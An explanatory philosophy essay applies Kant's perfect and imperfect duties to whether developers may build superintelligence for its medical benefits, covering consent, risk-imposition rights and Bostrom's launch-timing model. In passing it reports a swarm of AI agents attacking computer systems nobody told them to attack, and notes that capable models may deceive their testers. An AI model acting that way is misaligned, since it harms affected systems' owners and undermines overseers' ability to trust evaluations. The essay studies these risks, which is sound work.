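# Kant's Perfect and Imperfect Duties in the Dispute over Building Dangerous AI for Its Benefits

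## Kant's two kinds of duty and the choice over AI

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) divided moral duties into two kinds. A perfect duty is a strict duty to do or avoid a specific kind of act, such as the duty not to make lying promises, with no exception for the agent's own advantage. An imperfect duty is a wide duty to adopt an end, such as other people's happiness, and it leaves the agent some choice about how, when and how much to act on it. This division bears on the choice of whether to build dangerous AI for its benefits. People at the leading AI companies now say publicly that the technology they are building may kill everyone and that it may cure most diseases. Someone who judges acts by their total consequences will try to weigh the deaths against the cures. A Kantian must first ask whether the cures are the kind of reason that could justify the risk at all.

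### The choice in autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and gave his reasons on the social platform X. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Associated Press, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He wrote that they were racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field.

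Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the attempt to give AI systems the aims their makers intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote him and his colleague Samuel Marks, who said that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

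Geoffrey Irving gave a higher figure in October. He had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and then served as chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, published in TIME, Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He claimed no precision for the number, which expresses his view that the basic disputes about AI's future are still open and will stay open until it is too late to change course. He therefore wants a pause now, meaning a stop for a limited time or until some condition holds, whereas a halt has no set end.

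These numbers are personal judgements, and VandeHei and Allen concede that nobody can validate the warnings behind them. Some critics suspect the companies of talking up their products. That suspicion does not fit Coxon well, since Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still holds equity in OpenAI. Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he feared what a race would force the company to do later.

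Others think the danger is much smaller. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Franzen (2026) expects that any AI strong enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and that people would have other powerful AI systems to fight back with. Hubinger's remark about alignment counts against the first expectation, because nobody would need a plan to instil regard for people if it came with intelligence.

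The moral question does not depend heavily on the exact probability that AI would kill everyone, because Kant's tests apply to the principle a person acts on, given the situation as that person understands it. A builder who thinks the chance is one in ten, and builds, has to justify that choice even if the true chance turns out to be far lower.

Others have equally large hopes for AI. A few days after Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and bring about a world of abundance. His reasons are partly personal, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He nonetheless called for the industry to slow down, because AI had begun to do much of the work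 of building its own successors, and over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei thought a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage.

His remedy had three parts: outside evaluators working inside each company, agreed limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He did not propose a halt, writing that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits" or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He also rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, like a throw of dice, because its builders can change the odds by how they build it. He added that Anthropic would stop if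 he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### The Formula of Humanity

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant set out to find the supreme principle of morality. He called it the categorical imperative, a command that binds people whatever they want. He stated it in several versions, two of which matter here.

Kant's Formula of Universal Law requires people to act only on a maxim that they can at the same time will as a law for everyone. A maxim is the principle on which someone acts. It specifies what they mean to do, in what circumstances and for what purpose.

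The Formula of Humanity requires each person to treat humanity, in themselves and in anyone else, always at the same time as an end and never merely as a means. "Humanity" here is the capacity to set ends for oneself and pursue them by reason, which gives a person a standing that things lack. The word "merely" leaves room for some uses of people as means. A bus passenger uses the driver to get to town, and there is nothing wrong with that, because the driver has taken the job for purposes of their own. An agent treats a person merely as a means when they use that person in a way that disregards the person's standing as someone who chooses their own ends.

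Kant applied both formulas to the same four examples. Two concern duties to oneself (not to commit suicide, and to develop one's talents). The other two, a lying promise and a refusal to help, concern duties to other people, and the dispute over AI depends on the difference between these last two.

### The lying promise

A man needs money but knows that he will never be able to repay a loan, and that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to repay by a certain date. His maxim is to borrow on a false promise whenever he is short of money. Suppose everyone in need acted on this maxim as reliably as if it were a law of nature. Nobody would believe a promise to repay, and lenders would laugh at the attempt. The man's plan depends on trust in promises, which could not exist if everyone adopted the plan. So he cannot even think of his maxim as a universal law without contradiction. Kant holds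 that a maxim that fails in this way, through a contradiction in conception, conflicts with a strict, or perfect, duty.

*Perfect and Imperfect Duty* (2022), an article in the journal *Kantian Review*, argues that the liar's fault is making an exemption for himself. The test is therefore not a prediction that lying will have bad effects. The liar upholds the commitment to promising, since the lender must take his words as genuine, but also subverts it, since he does not regard himself as bound. Thieves likewise rely on the institution of property that they violate, because they take things in order to own them.

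The Formula of Humanity leads to the same conclusion for a different reason. The lender cannot agree to what the borrower is doing, because the plan works only if the lender does not know about it. The borrower has taken away the lender's chance to decide, and this is true whatever the money is for, even if it is for a neighbour's medicine.

### The refusal to help

In Kant's other example, a man whose life is going well sees people around him struggling. He wishes them no harm and will take nothing from them, but he does not care to contribute anything to their welfare. Kant grants that if everyone lived like this, the human race could carry on perfectly well, perhaps better than it does now, when people talk warmly of sympathy but cheat each other when they can. The man's principle therefore involves no contradiction in conception when it is made a universal law.

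Kant argues that the man still cannot will such a world. He will sometimes want other people's help, and if he willed indifference as a universal law, he would give up all hope of getting it. This is a contradiction in the will, which is the mark of a wide, or imperfect, duty.

A hardy person might answer that they would willingly go without help if it meant never having to give any. *Perfect and Imperfect Duty* suggests replying that the test concerns the reasoning by which someone adopts a principle for everybody, and that this reasoning must not depend on traits only some people have. "My needs matter and yours do not" cannot persuade the person to whom it is said. Hardiness is no better a basis, because most people lack it. The article summarizes the contrast in terms borrowed from the Kant scholar Stephen Engstrom, who places a contradiction in conception in what a person wills and a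 contradiction in the will in the willing.

Under the Formula of Humanity, the indifferent man uses no one, but he falls short because he does no more than leave people alone. Kant thinks that if other people really count as ends in themselves, we must also make their ends our own as far as possible.

### Exceptions and ends

In a footnote to the *Groundwork* (4:421, the volume and page in the standard German edition), Kant defines a perfect duty as one that admits no exception in the interest of inclination, his word for what a person happens to want. So the man's need for money does not exempt him from such a duty.

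The footnote rules out exceptions to a perfect duty for the sake of inclination, which excludes some reasons for building AI. Karpf (2026), a critic of Amodei's essay, points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and advertises a potential market of $30 trillion. If a perfect duty forbids imposing the risk, the wish to win that market cannot justify an exception. The case is harder for a builder who wants to cure cancer, who may also be acting on a duty, because the footnote does not rule out exceptions for the sake of another duty. Ruling those out requires the further thesis that perfect duties always prevail over imperfect ones. Salam (2014), in *Perfect and Imperfect Rights, Duties and Obligations*, attributes this priority claim to Kant and disputes it.

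In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant gives a fuller account of imperfect duties and names two ends that everyone has a duty to adopt, their own perfection and the happiness of others. He observes that other people can force someone to act but not to have an end. A duty to adopt an end governs a person's maxims rather than particular acts, so it cannot specify exactly what to do or how much. Kant calls the resulting room for choice "latitude," and his readers dispute how wide it is. The most relevant imperfect duty here is beneficence, the duty to make other people's permissible ends partly one's own and to help achieve them.

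Because imperfect duties allow latitude, Kant holds that someone who passes up one chance to help only lacks merit. They are guilty if they make it their principle not to help, as the indifferent man does, so imperfect duties are not optional. Kant took the term "imperfect" from natural law theorists such as Hugo Grotius and Samuel von Pufendorf. *Perfect and Imperfect Duty* recounts that, in their tradition, perfect duties were essential to human society and imperfect duties were beneficial to it. Kant kept the labels but replaced this criterion with his two contradiction tests.

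Salam counts twelve ways in which Kant distinguishes perfect from imperfect duties, including whether a duty admits of exceptions, whether it regulates actions or prescribes ends, and whether someone else has a right to its performance. Salam argues that the twelve are not entirely consistent, while *Perfect and Imperfect Duty* defends the coherence of Kant's account. The disagreement matters in practice because someone who shows that a duty meets one of these criteria cannot assume that it meets the others. For instance, showing that a duty is wide does not by itself show that one may set it aside.

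### Wronging someone

To wrong someone is to violate a right, or claim, that this particular person has against the agent. A person can also act badly without violating anyone's claim. The deceived lender has been wronged, because the promise was made to them and they can themselves demand the truth or their money back. The indifferent man acts badly too, but it is much less clear that he owed help to any particular person he ignores.

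*Perfect and Imperfect Duty* argues that imperfect duties to others do not correspond to rights. In its example, three people are stranded on separate rocks in a rising tide, and a rescuer has time to reach only two. Because the rescuer must choose whom to help, none of the three can have a claim to be saved rather than one of the others. Duties not to deceive or steal involve no such choice, since a person can fulfil them toward everyone at once. The article also allows that circumstances can remove the agent's latitude, so that the agent must help. If only one person were stranded, and the rescuer had a boat and nothing else to do, helping people on other days would be a poor excuse for not helping now.

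### Where the two sides stand

Those who object to building superintelligence can argue that it violates a perfect duty. Developers expose everyone to catastrophic risk, the chance that advanced AI kills most or all people or permanently disempowers them, and almost no one has agreed to this. Coxon's phrase about gambling with "our" lives expresses the complaint of someone whose life another person is betting. If the complaint is sound, developers wrong the people they expose, and those people may demand that the developers stop.

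The comparison with the lying promise is imperfect. The borrower needs the lender's trust to get the money, whereas a developer does not need to endanger bystanders to find a cure, so the danger is a side effect. The objectors therefore have to show that imposing such a risk on people without their agreement also disregards their standing as choosers, or that it breaks some other strict duty. They must also answer Amodei's point about the dice. He would describe his maxim as building only with enough care to make the risk very small, which is a different maxim from gambling. It remains an open question whether a company can honestly claim to act on that maxim while its own head of alignment science says it has no plan for superintelligence.

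On the other side, cures and longer lives seem to fall under the duty of beneficence. Economic growth does so only to the extent that it helps people reach their own ends, which lends some support to Mittelstadt and Wachter's (2026) demand, in *Expert Comment*, that the public ask for more than promises of growth. Beneficence gives developers a moral reason to pursue cures, but it does not obviously give any sick person a right to have developers build superintelligence.

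Amodei's verb "deprive" suggests something stronger than failing to help, since it ordinarily means taking away what people have or have a claim to. The indifferent man in Kant's example declines to help, but he takes nothing from anybody. A government that orders a halt goes further than he does, because it prevents others from helping. Some defenders of AI development can therefore say that a halt would itself wrong the people waiting for a cure.

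Two questions remain. Can cures, longer lives and abundance ever justify exposing all of humanity to catastrophic risk? Would stopping AI development wrong the people who need those goods?

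## The case that no benefit can justify the risk

Someone who thinks that even a cure for every disease could not justify building superintelligence can argue from Kant's division of duties as follows.

1. Building superintelligence exposes everyone to a risk of death, for the sake of a project that almost none of them chose.
2. Exposing people to that risk without their agreement breaches a perfect duty.
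3. The benefits that builders hope for, such as cures, longer lives and abundance, fall under an imperfect duty, the duty of beneficence.
4. No one may breach a perfect duty in order to fulfil an imperfect one.

It follows that nobody may build superintelligence for the sake of these benefits. None of the premises depends on the size of the benefits, so promising greater ones does not change the conclusion. Premise 4 applies equally to a cure for one rare cancer and a cure for all cancers, since both fall under the same duty.

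Premise 1 is partly a factual claim. Someone like Franzen, who expects a very intelligent AI to value humanity, will reject it, but a builder who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten cannot reject it. Premise 3 fits Kant's account of beneficence if nobody has a right to the cures. Premise 4 is the priority claim, which Salam disputes, and it needs its own defence.

The argument depends most on premise 2, that imposing the risk breaches a perfect duty. Someone who rejects the priority claim may still think that breaching a perfect duty requires an extraordinary justification. But if building the AI breaches no perfect duty, the priority claim doesn't apply, and the decision is about how best to promote people's welfare, a matter on which Kant allows latitude.

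### Danger as a side effect

The most direct support for premise 2 would be the Formula of Humanity, on the grounds that developers treat the rest of humanity merely as a means. But treating people merely as a means requires using them in some way, and it is doubtful that developers use the people they endanger.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* describes a pilot who drops bombs solely to kill enemy combatants but foresees that the bombs will harm innocent bystanders. On one account, an agent uses someone by intentionally doing something to them to secure an end. The pilot does nothing intentionally to the bystanders, so he does not use them, though his conduct may still be wrong. A narrower account adds that the agent must intend the other person's presence or participation to contribute to the end. On that account, an usher who pushes a spectator aside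 to reach a child falling through a balcony railing does not use the spectator, because the spectator is only in the way.

Developers are like the pilot in this respect. A company's plan to cure cancer with superintelligence endangers the life of a farmer on another continent, but the plan would work just as well if the farmer did not exist.

People whose writing is used to train AI models come closer to being used themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether using information derived from a person counts as using the person. Even if it does, the complaint would be about the use of their writing, and it would also apply to a perfectly safe AI.

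A Kantian could also reply that acting rightly takes more than not using people. Kant thought it wrong to show contempt for someone even when one is not using them. People must also be treated as ends in themselves, and a company that bets the farmer's life without asking her hardly does that. This seems right, but it does not yet establish a perfect duty, because the objector still has to identify a definite kind of act that is strictly forbidden. A man who refuses to help anybody also fails to treat people fully as ends, and the duty he neglects is imperfect.

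### The duty not to endanger people

The obvious basis for the argument is a perfect duty not to kill people, or endanger their lives, without their agreement. This avoids the difficulty about side effects, because the company violates the duty by putting the farmer's life at risk, whether or not she plays any part in its plan.

It also makes clear whom the company wrongs. Steigleder argues in *Risk and Rights* (2012) that people have a right that others not subject them to certain risks of harm. If so, the farmer has a complaint even if the catastrophe never happens. Some philosophers go further and argue that exposure to risk is itself a harm because it frustrates a person's interests or diminishes their autonomy. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a legal parallel. Its argument that states must regulate AI starts from the right to life, which it treats as the core right from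 which the others flow. It also accepts that using AI may sometimes be the preferred way to advance human rights.

This change, however, makes the amount of risk matter. A lie wrongs the lender whether or not he loses money, and it makes little sense to ask how much deceit is acceptable per loan, but we do have to ask how much danger is acceptable. *Absolutist AI* (2023) points out that a duty to avoid killing does not specify how much risk of killing is allowed. If the duty covers only acts that are certain to kill, it permits terrible gambles, and if it covers every act with any chance of killing, it forbids small risks that nearly everyone thinks permissible. The argument therefore needs some account of where the forbidden risks begin. It matters again whether AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone or one in a million, a dispute that a Kantian might have hoped to set aside.

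Agreement also narrows the conclusion. People can release others from this duty by accepting the risk, as a patient does before an operation. The argument therefore shows at most that no benefit can justify imposing the risk on people who have not accepted it.

Philosophers who defend rights against risk usually allow further exceptions. Song, in *Rights Against High-Level Risk Impositions* (2019), argues that an act infringes rights only if it imposes a high risk of harm, and that even a highly risky act can be permissible if it meets a condition of consent, reciprocity or disaster prevention. Steigleder balances the rights of the people at risk against the rights of those who impose it, and a later paper, *On the Criteria of the Rightful Imposition of Otherwise Impermissible Risks* (2018), discusses when people may impose risks that are ordinarily prohibited. The duty is still perfect,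 since it forbids doing a definite thing to definite people, and the agent's own advantage does not excuse a breach. But these exceptions let a builder argue that building AI falls outside the duty's scope, without having to claim that beneficence overrides it.

### Three present-day objectors

Several prominent critics of the AI companies reach a similar conclusion, although they do not get there through Kant.

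In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their two closest relatives as a canal bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström expects any sane passenger to decline, and he compares the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was then about to release the model GPT-5. He admits that nobody had a reliable probability for a catastrophe caused by GPT-5, and that the model might do far more good than saving five minutes. But he adds that eight billion lives were at stake and that Altman, unlike the driver, had asked very few of the people at risk, or perhaps none.

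GPT-5 came out that same month and did not cause a global catastrophe. Häggström would not think this vindicated the decision, judging by what he writes about the first nuclear test in 1945. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had concluded that the explosion was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, but they wrote in their report that further work on the question was "highly desirable". The test went ahead anyway. Häggström's point is that the people in charge did not know then, as we do now, that the atmosphere could not have ignited.

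Häggström asks what kind of consent would be enough, and first considers medical informed consent, where each patient can refuse. If every person on Earth had a veto over projects that affect them, no large project could proceed, and much of the technological progress that has made people wealthier would have been impossible. Yet anything less than a veto exposes some people to risks they never agreed to. He concludes that the medical idea does not fit engineering on this scale, and asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters are well informed about it. He saw nothing of the kind in 2025, and judged it "morally impermissible" for the leading companies to go on building ever more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees of safety.

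Häggström made the demand more definite in *Full speed ahead!*, a 2026 essay against Amodei and against a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that favours building superintelligence early. He asks for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population", which he thinks is a reasonable requirement before the most momentous action in human history. He is dismayed that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent.

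Majority consent is a political standard, and it does not quite satisfy the duty described above, which developers would owe to each person separately. If 70% of eight billion people voted to go ahead, the other 2.4 billion would still face the danger against their will. A Kantian who accepts Häggström's demand has to explain how a vote can release a company from its duty to those who voted no.

Häggström does not have this problem because he compares probabilities and outcomes rather than arguing as a Kantian. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, which he calls an awful lot of corpses to build a single product on. He distrusts such calculations when the probabilities are tiny and refuses to base a prohibition on them alone, but he gives them serious weight. He also leaves open how large the benefits would have to be to justify a very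 small risk.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, says "I am not a deontologist" in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), a reply to a critique of calls for companies to stop on their own. A deontologist holds that some acts are wrong in themselves, whatever good they bring about. Mowshowitz nonetheless agrees that building a thing that might kill everyone is "deontologically evil". He thinks the obvious response is to stop building it, and that anyone who carries on needs "a damn good reason". This position puts the burden of proof on the builder, but it is weaker than the conclusion of the four premises because it allows that a good enough reason might exist. It also does not address the priority claim.

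The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks makes a narrower argument in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 9 September 2026). He argues that many people at the leading AI companies are drawn to total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the largest sum of wellbeing across all sentient beings. If AIs could one day feel more pleasure than humans and exist in far greater numbers, the theory could favour giving them nearly all resources, even at the cost of human survival. Hendrycks worries that, if they had to choose between keeping humans safe and the prospect of a cosmos full of blissful machines, some of these employees would accept a risk of extinction, though he does not accuse them of wanting it. He thinks a small group should not be allowed to gamble the future of civilization.

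The essay relies a good deal on how appalling most people would find these conclusions, which does not by itself refute utilitarianism. Hendrycks recommends replacing it with "Eigenism" rather than Kant's ethics. Eigenism holds that people should care about others' wellbeing in proportion to how closely they are connected to them, whereas for Kant a stranger has the same standing as a daughter. Eigenism also gives no obvious reason to refuse a gamble for the sake of human patients, especially if they are one's own relatives. Hendrycks's objection is strongest against builders who would risk humanity for the happiness of AIs, and Amodei, who writes about curing human diseases, is not obviously one of them.

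None of the three, then, is a Kantian. They all object that a few people are betting everyone else's lives without asking. One can object to this without holding that a strict duty always overrides a wide one, but then a good enough reason, or a broad enough vote, could make the bet permissible.

### Driving, flying and vaccines

The most familiar objection to the argument is that it forbids too much. Every driver might run somebody over. An aircraft can fall on people who have never flown, and a vaccination programme that saves thousands of lives may, very rarely, kill someone who would never have caught the disease. Nicholas Decker's *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives similar everyday examples. A person who talks to a friend may pass on the flu, and one who plays outside might even catch an illness that wipes out humanity. Decker argues from such cases that a deontologist can hardly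 oppose advanced AI without hypocrisy. Holm's *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) discusses the general problem that a right against being put at risk seems to rule out all ordinary activities.

Since hardly anyone believes that driving is always wrong, a defender of the argument has to say what makes AI different.

Shared benefits do not separate the risks of traffic from those of AI. The people whom traffic endangers also benefit from it, since even someone who never drives eats food that came by lorry. But Amodei and others expect AI to bring cures and abundance to everybody, and on their account its benefits would be much larger than those of cars. If sharing in the benefits were enough to make a risk permissible, that would favour the builders. However, benefiting someone is different from having their agreement. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling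 patient just because the patient is likely to gain from it.

Reciprocity is a better reply. Drivers endanger one another to roughly the same degree, and each accepts the danger from others in return for the freedom to drive. The farmer cannot expose an AI company's staff to a comparable risk, and she gets no such freedom in exchange for her own exposure. But on its own, this reply would also rule out some ordinary risks. People who never fly still live under flight paths, and small children are at risk from cars without putting any driver at risk. To account for these cases, the defender must look at everyday life as a whole, in which nearly everyone imposes some small dangers on others and tolerates some in return. Even then, almost nobody imposes anything like a chance of human extinction.

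The most obvious difference is the size of the risk. Häggström would not mind if his taxi driver attempted a manoeuvre with a 10<sup>-30</sup> probability of being fatal. He reckons that even crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. So some level of extinction risk must be acceptable, but it is hard to say which. In 2023 a group of AI safety researchers proposed developing AI slowly enough to make existential risk negligible, and gave "under 0.001% per century" as an example. In the same year the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that everyone has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept for the sake of continued AI development, and put his own at 2%. Hubinger's estimate, more than 10% within a decade, is at least five times Aaronson's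 limit and ten thousand times the researchers' example.

The risk from AI is also well above the risk from traffic. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, or roughly 0.015% of humanity. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years, spread evenly, gives each person about a 1% chance of dying each year, which is some seventy times as high. Road deaths also result from the combined actions of more than a billion drivers, so any one driver poses very little danger to any particular stranger, whereas a single company might cause an entire AI catastrophe.

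A risk limit that suits driving may be too high for AI. *Absolutist AI* criticizes theories that ignore any risk below a fixed probability, because they overlook the severity of the harm. They treat a small chance of killing one person the same as an equal chance of killing a billion, even though the second is worse. Häggström notes that a company that allows itself a 2% risk of extinction for one model will presumably allow it for the next, and that its competitors will do the same. If the risks are independent, 35 such releases would make extinction more likely than survival. This should especially trouble a Kantian, who tests a maxim by asking whether everyone could act on it. If all developers accepted a 2% risk whenever the benefits looked good enough, humanity would probably go extinct and the benefits would be lost.

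The reply is weak because it depends on the estimate of the risk. A builder who sincerely puts the risk at one in a billion can say that AI belongs with driving. Häggström answers that developers must show convincingly, before they release a model, that the risk is small. He does not believe their present tests can show this, because no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a capable enough model may deceive its testers. His demand seems fair when builders are risking other people's lives, but a builder's failure to meet it shows only that the builder has not earned the exemption, not that the risk is high.

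The argument may be able to rely less on numbers. In *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024), Smith separates two ideas of risk, one based on probability and the other on what is normal. When a careful driver kills a pedestrian, something out of the ordinary has usually happened, such as a brake failure. If developers built a superintelligence without knowing how to give it the right aims, a disaster would need no such special explanation. It would be more like an accident caused by driving blindfolded, which is to be expected even if the road happens to be nearly empty. This distinguishes AI from ordinary driving only for people who already believe that a superintelligence would go wrong unless someone had worked out how to prevent it, and Franzen believes the opposite.

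The last reply concerns public authorisation. Governments license drivers, certify aircraft and approve vaccines. Citizens can vote for lower speed limits or stricter trials, and injured people can often claim compensation. On Häggström's account, the leading AI companies have no comparable mandate. This difference is real, but voters could remove it by granting a mandate. The mandate would have to come from more than one country, because a vote in the United States could not authorise a company to endanger people in India. This is presumably why Häggström speaks of the world's population.

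One strategy Holm examines for avoiding paralysis is to deny that rights are absolute and hold that whoever infringes a right owes compensation. This works tolerably well for a broken leg, but not for human extinction, which would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation.

So everyday cases such as driving do not refute the argument, as long as it rests on a duty not to impose large, one-sided and unauthorised risks of death. They do rule out the simpler version, which forbids exposing people to any danger they have not agreed to. A builder who accepts this can still appeal to the exception that *Rights Against High-Level Risk Impositions* makes for acts that prevent a disaster. Bostrom thinks the disaster is already under way, and likens superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

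## The case from cures and longer lives

If Bostrom's comparison with surgery is right, refusing to build superintelligence is not a safe choice, because without it everyone now alive will eventually die. The case for building it then depends on how much longer and better people would live if it worked, and how much risk that would be worth.

### What the builders promise

Amodei gave an early and detailed account of the benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024. He imagined AI systems more capable than Nobel prize winners in most fields, and predicted that they would produce fifty to a hundred years' worth of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years. He expected treatments for nearly all infectious diseases, an end to most cancers, cures for genetic diseases and a way to prevent Alzheimer's. He thought the human lifespan might double to about 150 years,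 continuing the twentieth-century trend. He also hoped for cures for most mental illness and very fast economic growth in poor countries.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei turned to the dangers, including AI systems with aims nobody intended, new biological weapons, dictators who use AI to keep power, and mass unemployment. He still thought humanity's chances were good if it acted carefully, and he did not think anyone could stop the technology, since other companies and countries would keep building it.

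In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how much danger the benefits would be worth, which neither essay does. He is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Bostrom argues that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

### Forty years or fourteen hundred

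Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age of the world's population (a little over 30). With it, he assumes medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a twenty-year-old in a rich country. A twenty-year-old there has about a 0.07% chance of dying in any year, and someone who faced that chance every year would live another 1,400 years on average.

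Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching gives the average person (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives 40. So launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The limit depends only on the ratio between the two life expectancies. If superintelligence would leave people with 60 years instead of 40, perhaps because ageing proves very hard to stop, the limit falls to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom also considers improvements in the quality of life. If each year after the launch is worth two of today's years, this limit rises to 67%, and to 93% if each is worth ten.

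The same formula applies to less extreme hopes. If AI let people live to 150, as Amodei hoped in 2024, the average person would have about 117 years left, and the limit would be about 66%. At Hubinger's figure of 10%, launching raises life expectancy if success would add more than about four and a half years to the average life. At Irving's 50%, success would have to double the time people have left.

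A cure for a single disease might add less than four and a half years, because someone saved from cancer at 85 will probably die of something else before long. So although builders often talk about cancer, the argument for accepting a large risk relies mostly on slowing or reversing ageing.

### When to launch

Besides launching AI now or never launching it, people could wait while researchers make it safer, though some of them would die in the meantime. Bostrom therefore asks how long it is worth waiting.

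Suppose the risk is 20% today and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, so that it falls to 18% after a year. In Bostrom's model, each person also has a 2.5% chance of dying of something else during that year, because he treats 40 years of remaining life as a constant annual risk of 1 in 40. Someone's chance of surviving to enjoy the benefits is 80% if the launch happens now and about 80% (0.975 × 82%) if it happens in a year, so waiting makes almost no difference. If today's risk is 50% instead, waiting a year is clearly worthwhile, because the chance rises from 50% to nearly 54%.

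More generally, it follows from Bostrom's equations that people should launch as soon as the risk falls below

(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*),

where *m*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly risk of death before the launch (1/40), *m*<sub>1</sub> is the yearly risk after a successful one (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety research shrinks the danger. If research removes a tenth of the danger each year, the threshold is about 19%. If it removes half, the threshold is about 3%, since each further year of waiting achieves so much.

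Waits are short when progress is very fast, because the launch is soon safe enough, and when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little while people keep dying. Waits are longest when progress is moderate and the initial risk is high.

Bostrom then adds three complications. He first discounts the future by 3% a year, so a year of life counts for less the later it comes. Next, he assumes life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. Finally, he assumes people are averse to risk and would not stake the years they have on an even chance of doubling them. The table shows the best waiting time when research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Each row adds one assumption to those in the row above.

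| Assumptions | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future discounted by 3% a year | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People averse to risk | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

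Under the last row's assumptions, the risk at launch is 18% if it started at 20%, and about 21% if it started at 50% or 80%. Even in the second row, which has the longest waits, people who started with a risk of 20% or more would launch once it had fallen to about 15%.

Discounting matters more than the table suggests, because it also lowers the 97% limit, which is the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years of expected life are worth only about 33 years, and the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18, so the limit falls to 44%. It is 61% at a rate of 1.5% and 32% at 5%. Someone who discounts future years even slightly should therefore not rely on the 97% figure.

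A better life after the launch favors launching sooner, but only up to a point. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, with the same 3% discount rate, people should still wait whenever the risk is above about 34%, however good that life would be, because a larger benefit also gives them more reason to make sure they get it.

Bostrom thinks safety research would speed up once developers had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he uses loosely for AI at or near the level of superintelligence, because researchers could then study the actual system and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and safety research removes risk at 10% a year until it arrives. The rate then rises to 70% a year for about four months, falls to 25% for the following year, and falls further after that. The best pause between building AGI and launching it lasts less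 than four months if the initial risk is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%.

Bostrom finds that if people could also bring AGI forward, they often should. In the same scenario, with an initial risk of 20%, they would build it at once and launch it 1.3 years from now instead of 5.3. On his figures, the launch would then carry a risk of about 10% instead of 8%. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to pause before putting it to full use.

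Bostrom also considers what happens if people do not know the risk and can only run imperfect tests. They should then launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This partly supports Amodei's objection to the image of dice, since developers can both reduce the risk and learn about it as they go. But in this version, which starts with seven equally likely levels of risk from 1% to 99%, the average risk at launch is still above 10% in five of Bostrom's eight scenarios.

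### The old, the sick and the poor

A launch date that suits one person may be bad for another. Suppose superintelligence would add twenty years to everyone's life. Someone with two years left would live longer on average by accepting any risk of being killed by it below 91%. A child with 75 years ahead would live longer on average only if that risk were below 21%. The child can also wait for a safer launch, unlike the person with two years left.

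Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch. On that view, a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who has less. The old and the sick have less life left, and the poor have less to lose and more to gain from abundance. Poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom thinks their people can still expect fewer remaining years on average than people in rich countries. He gives no figures for how far this priority would shift the best launch date.

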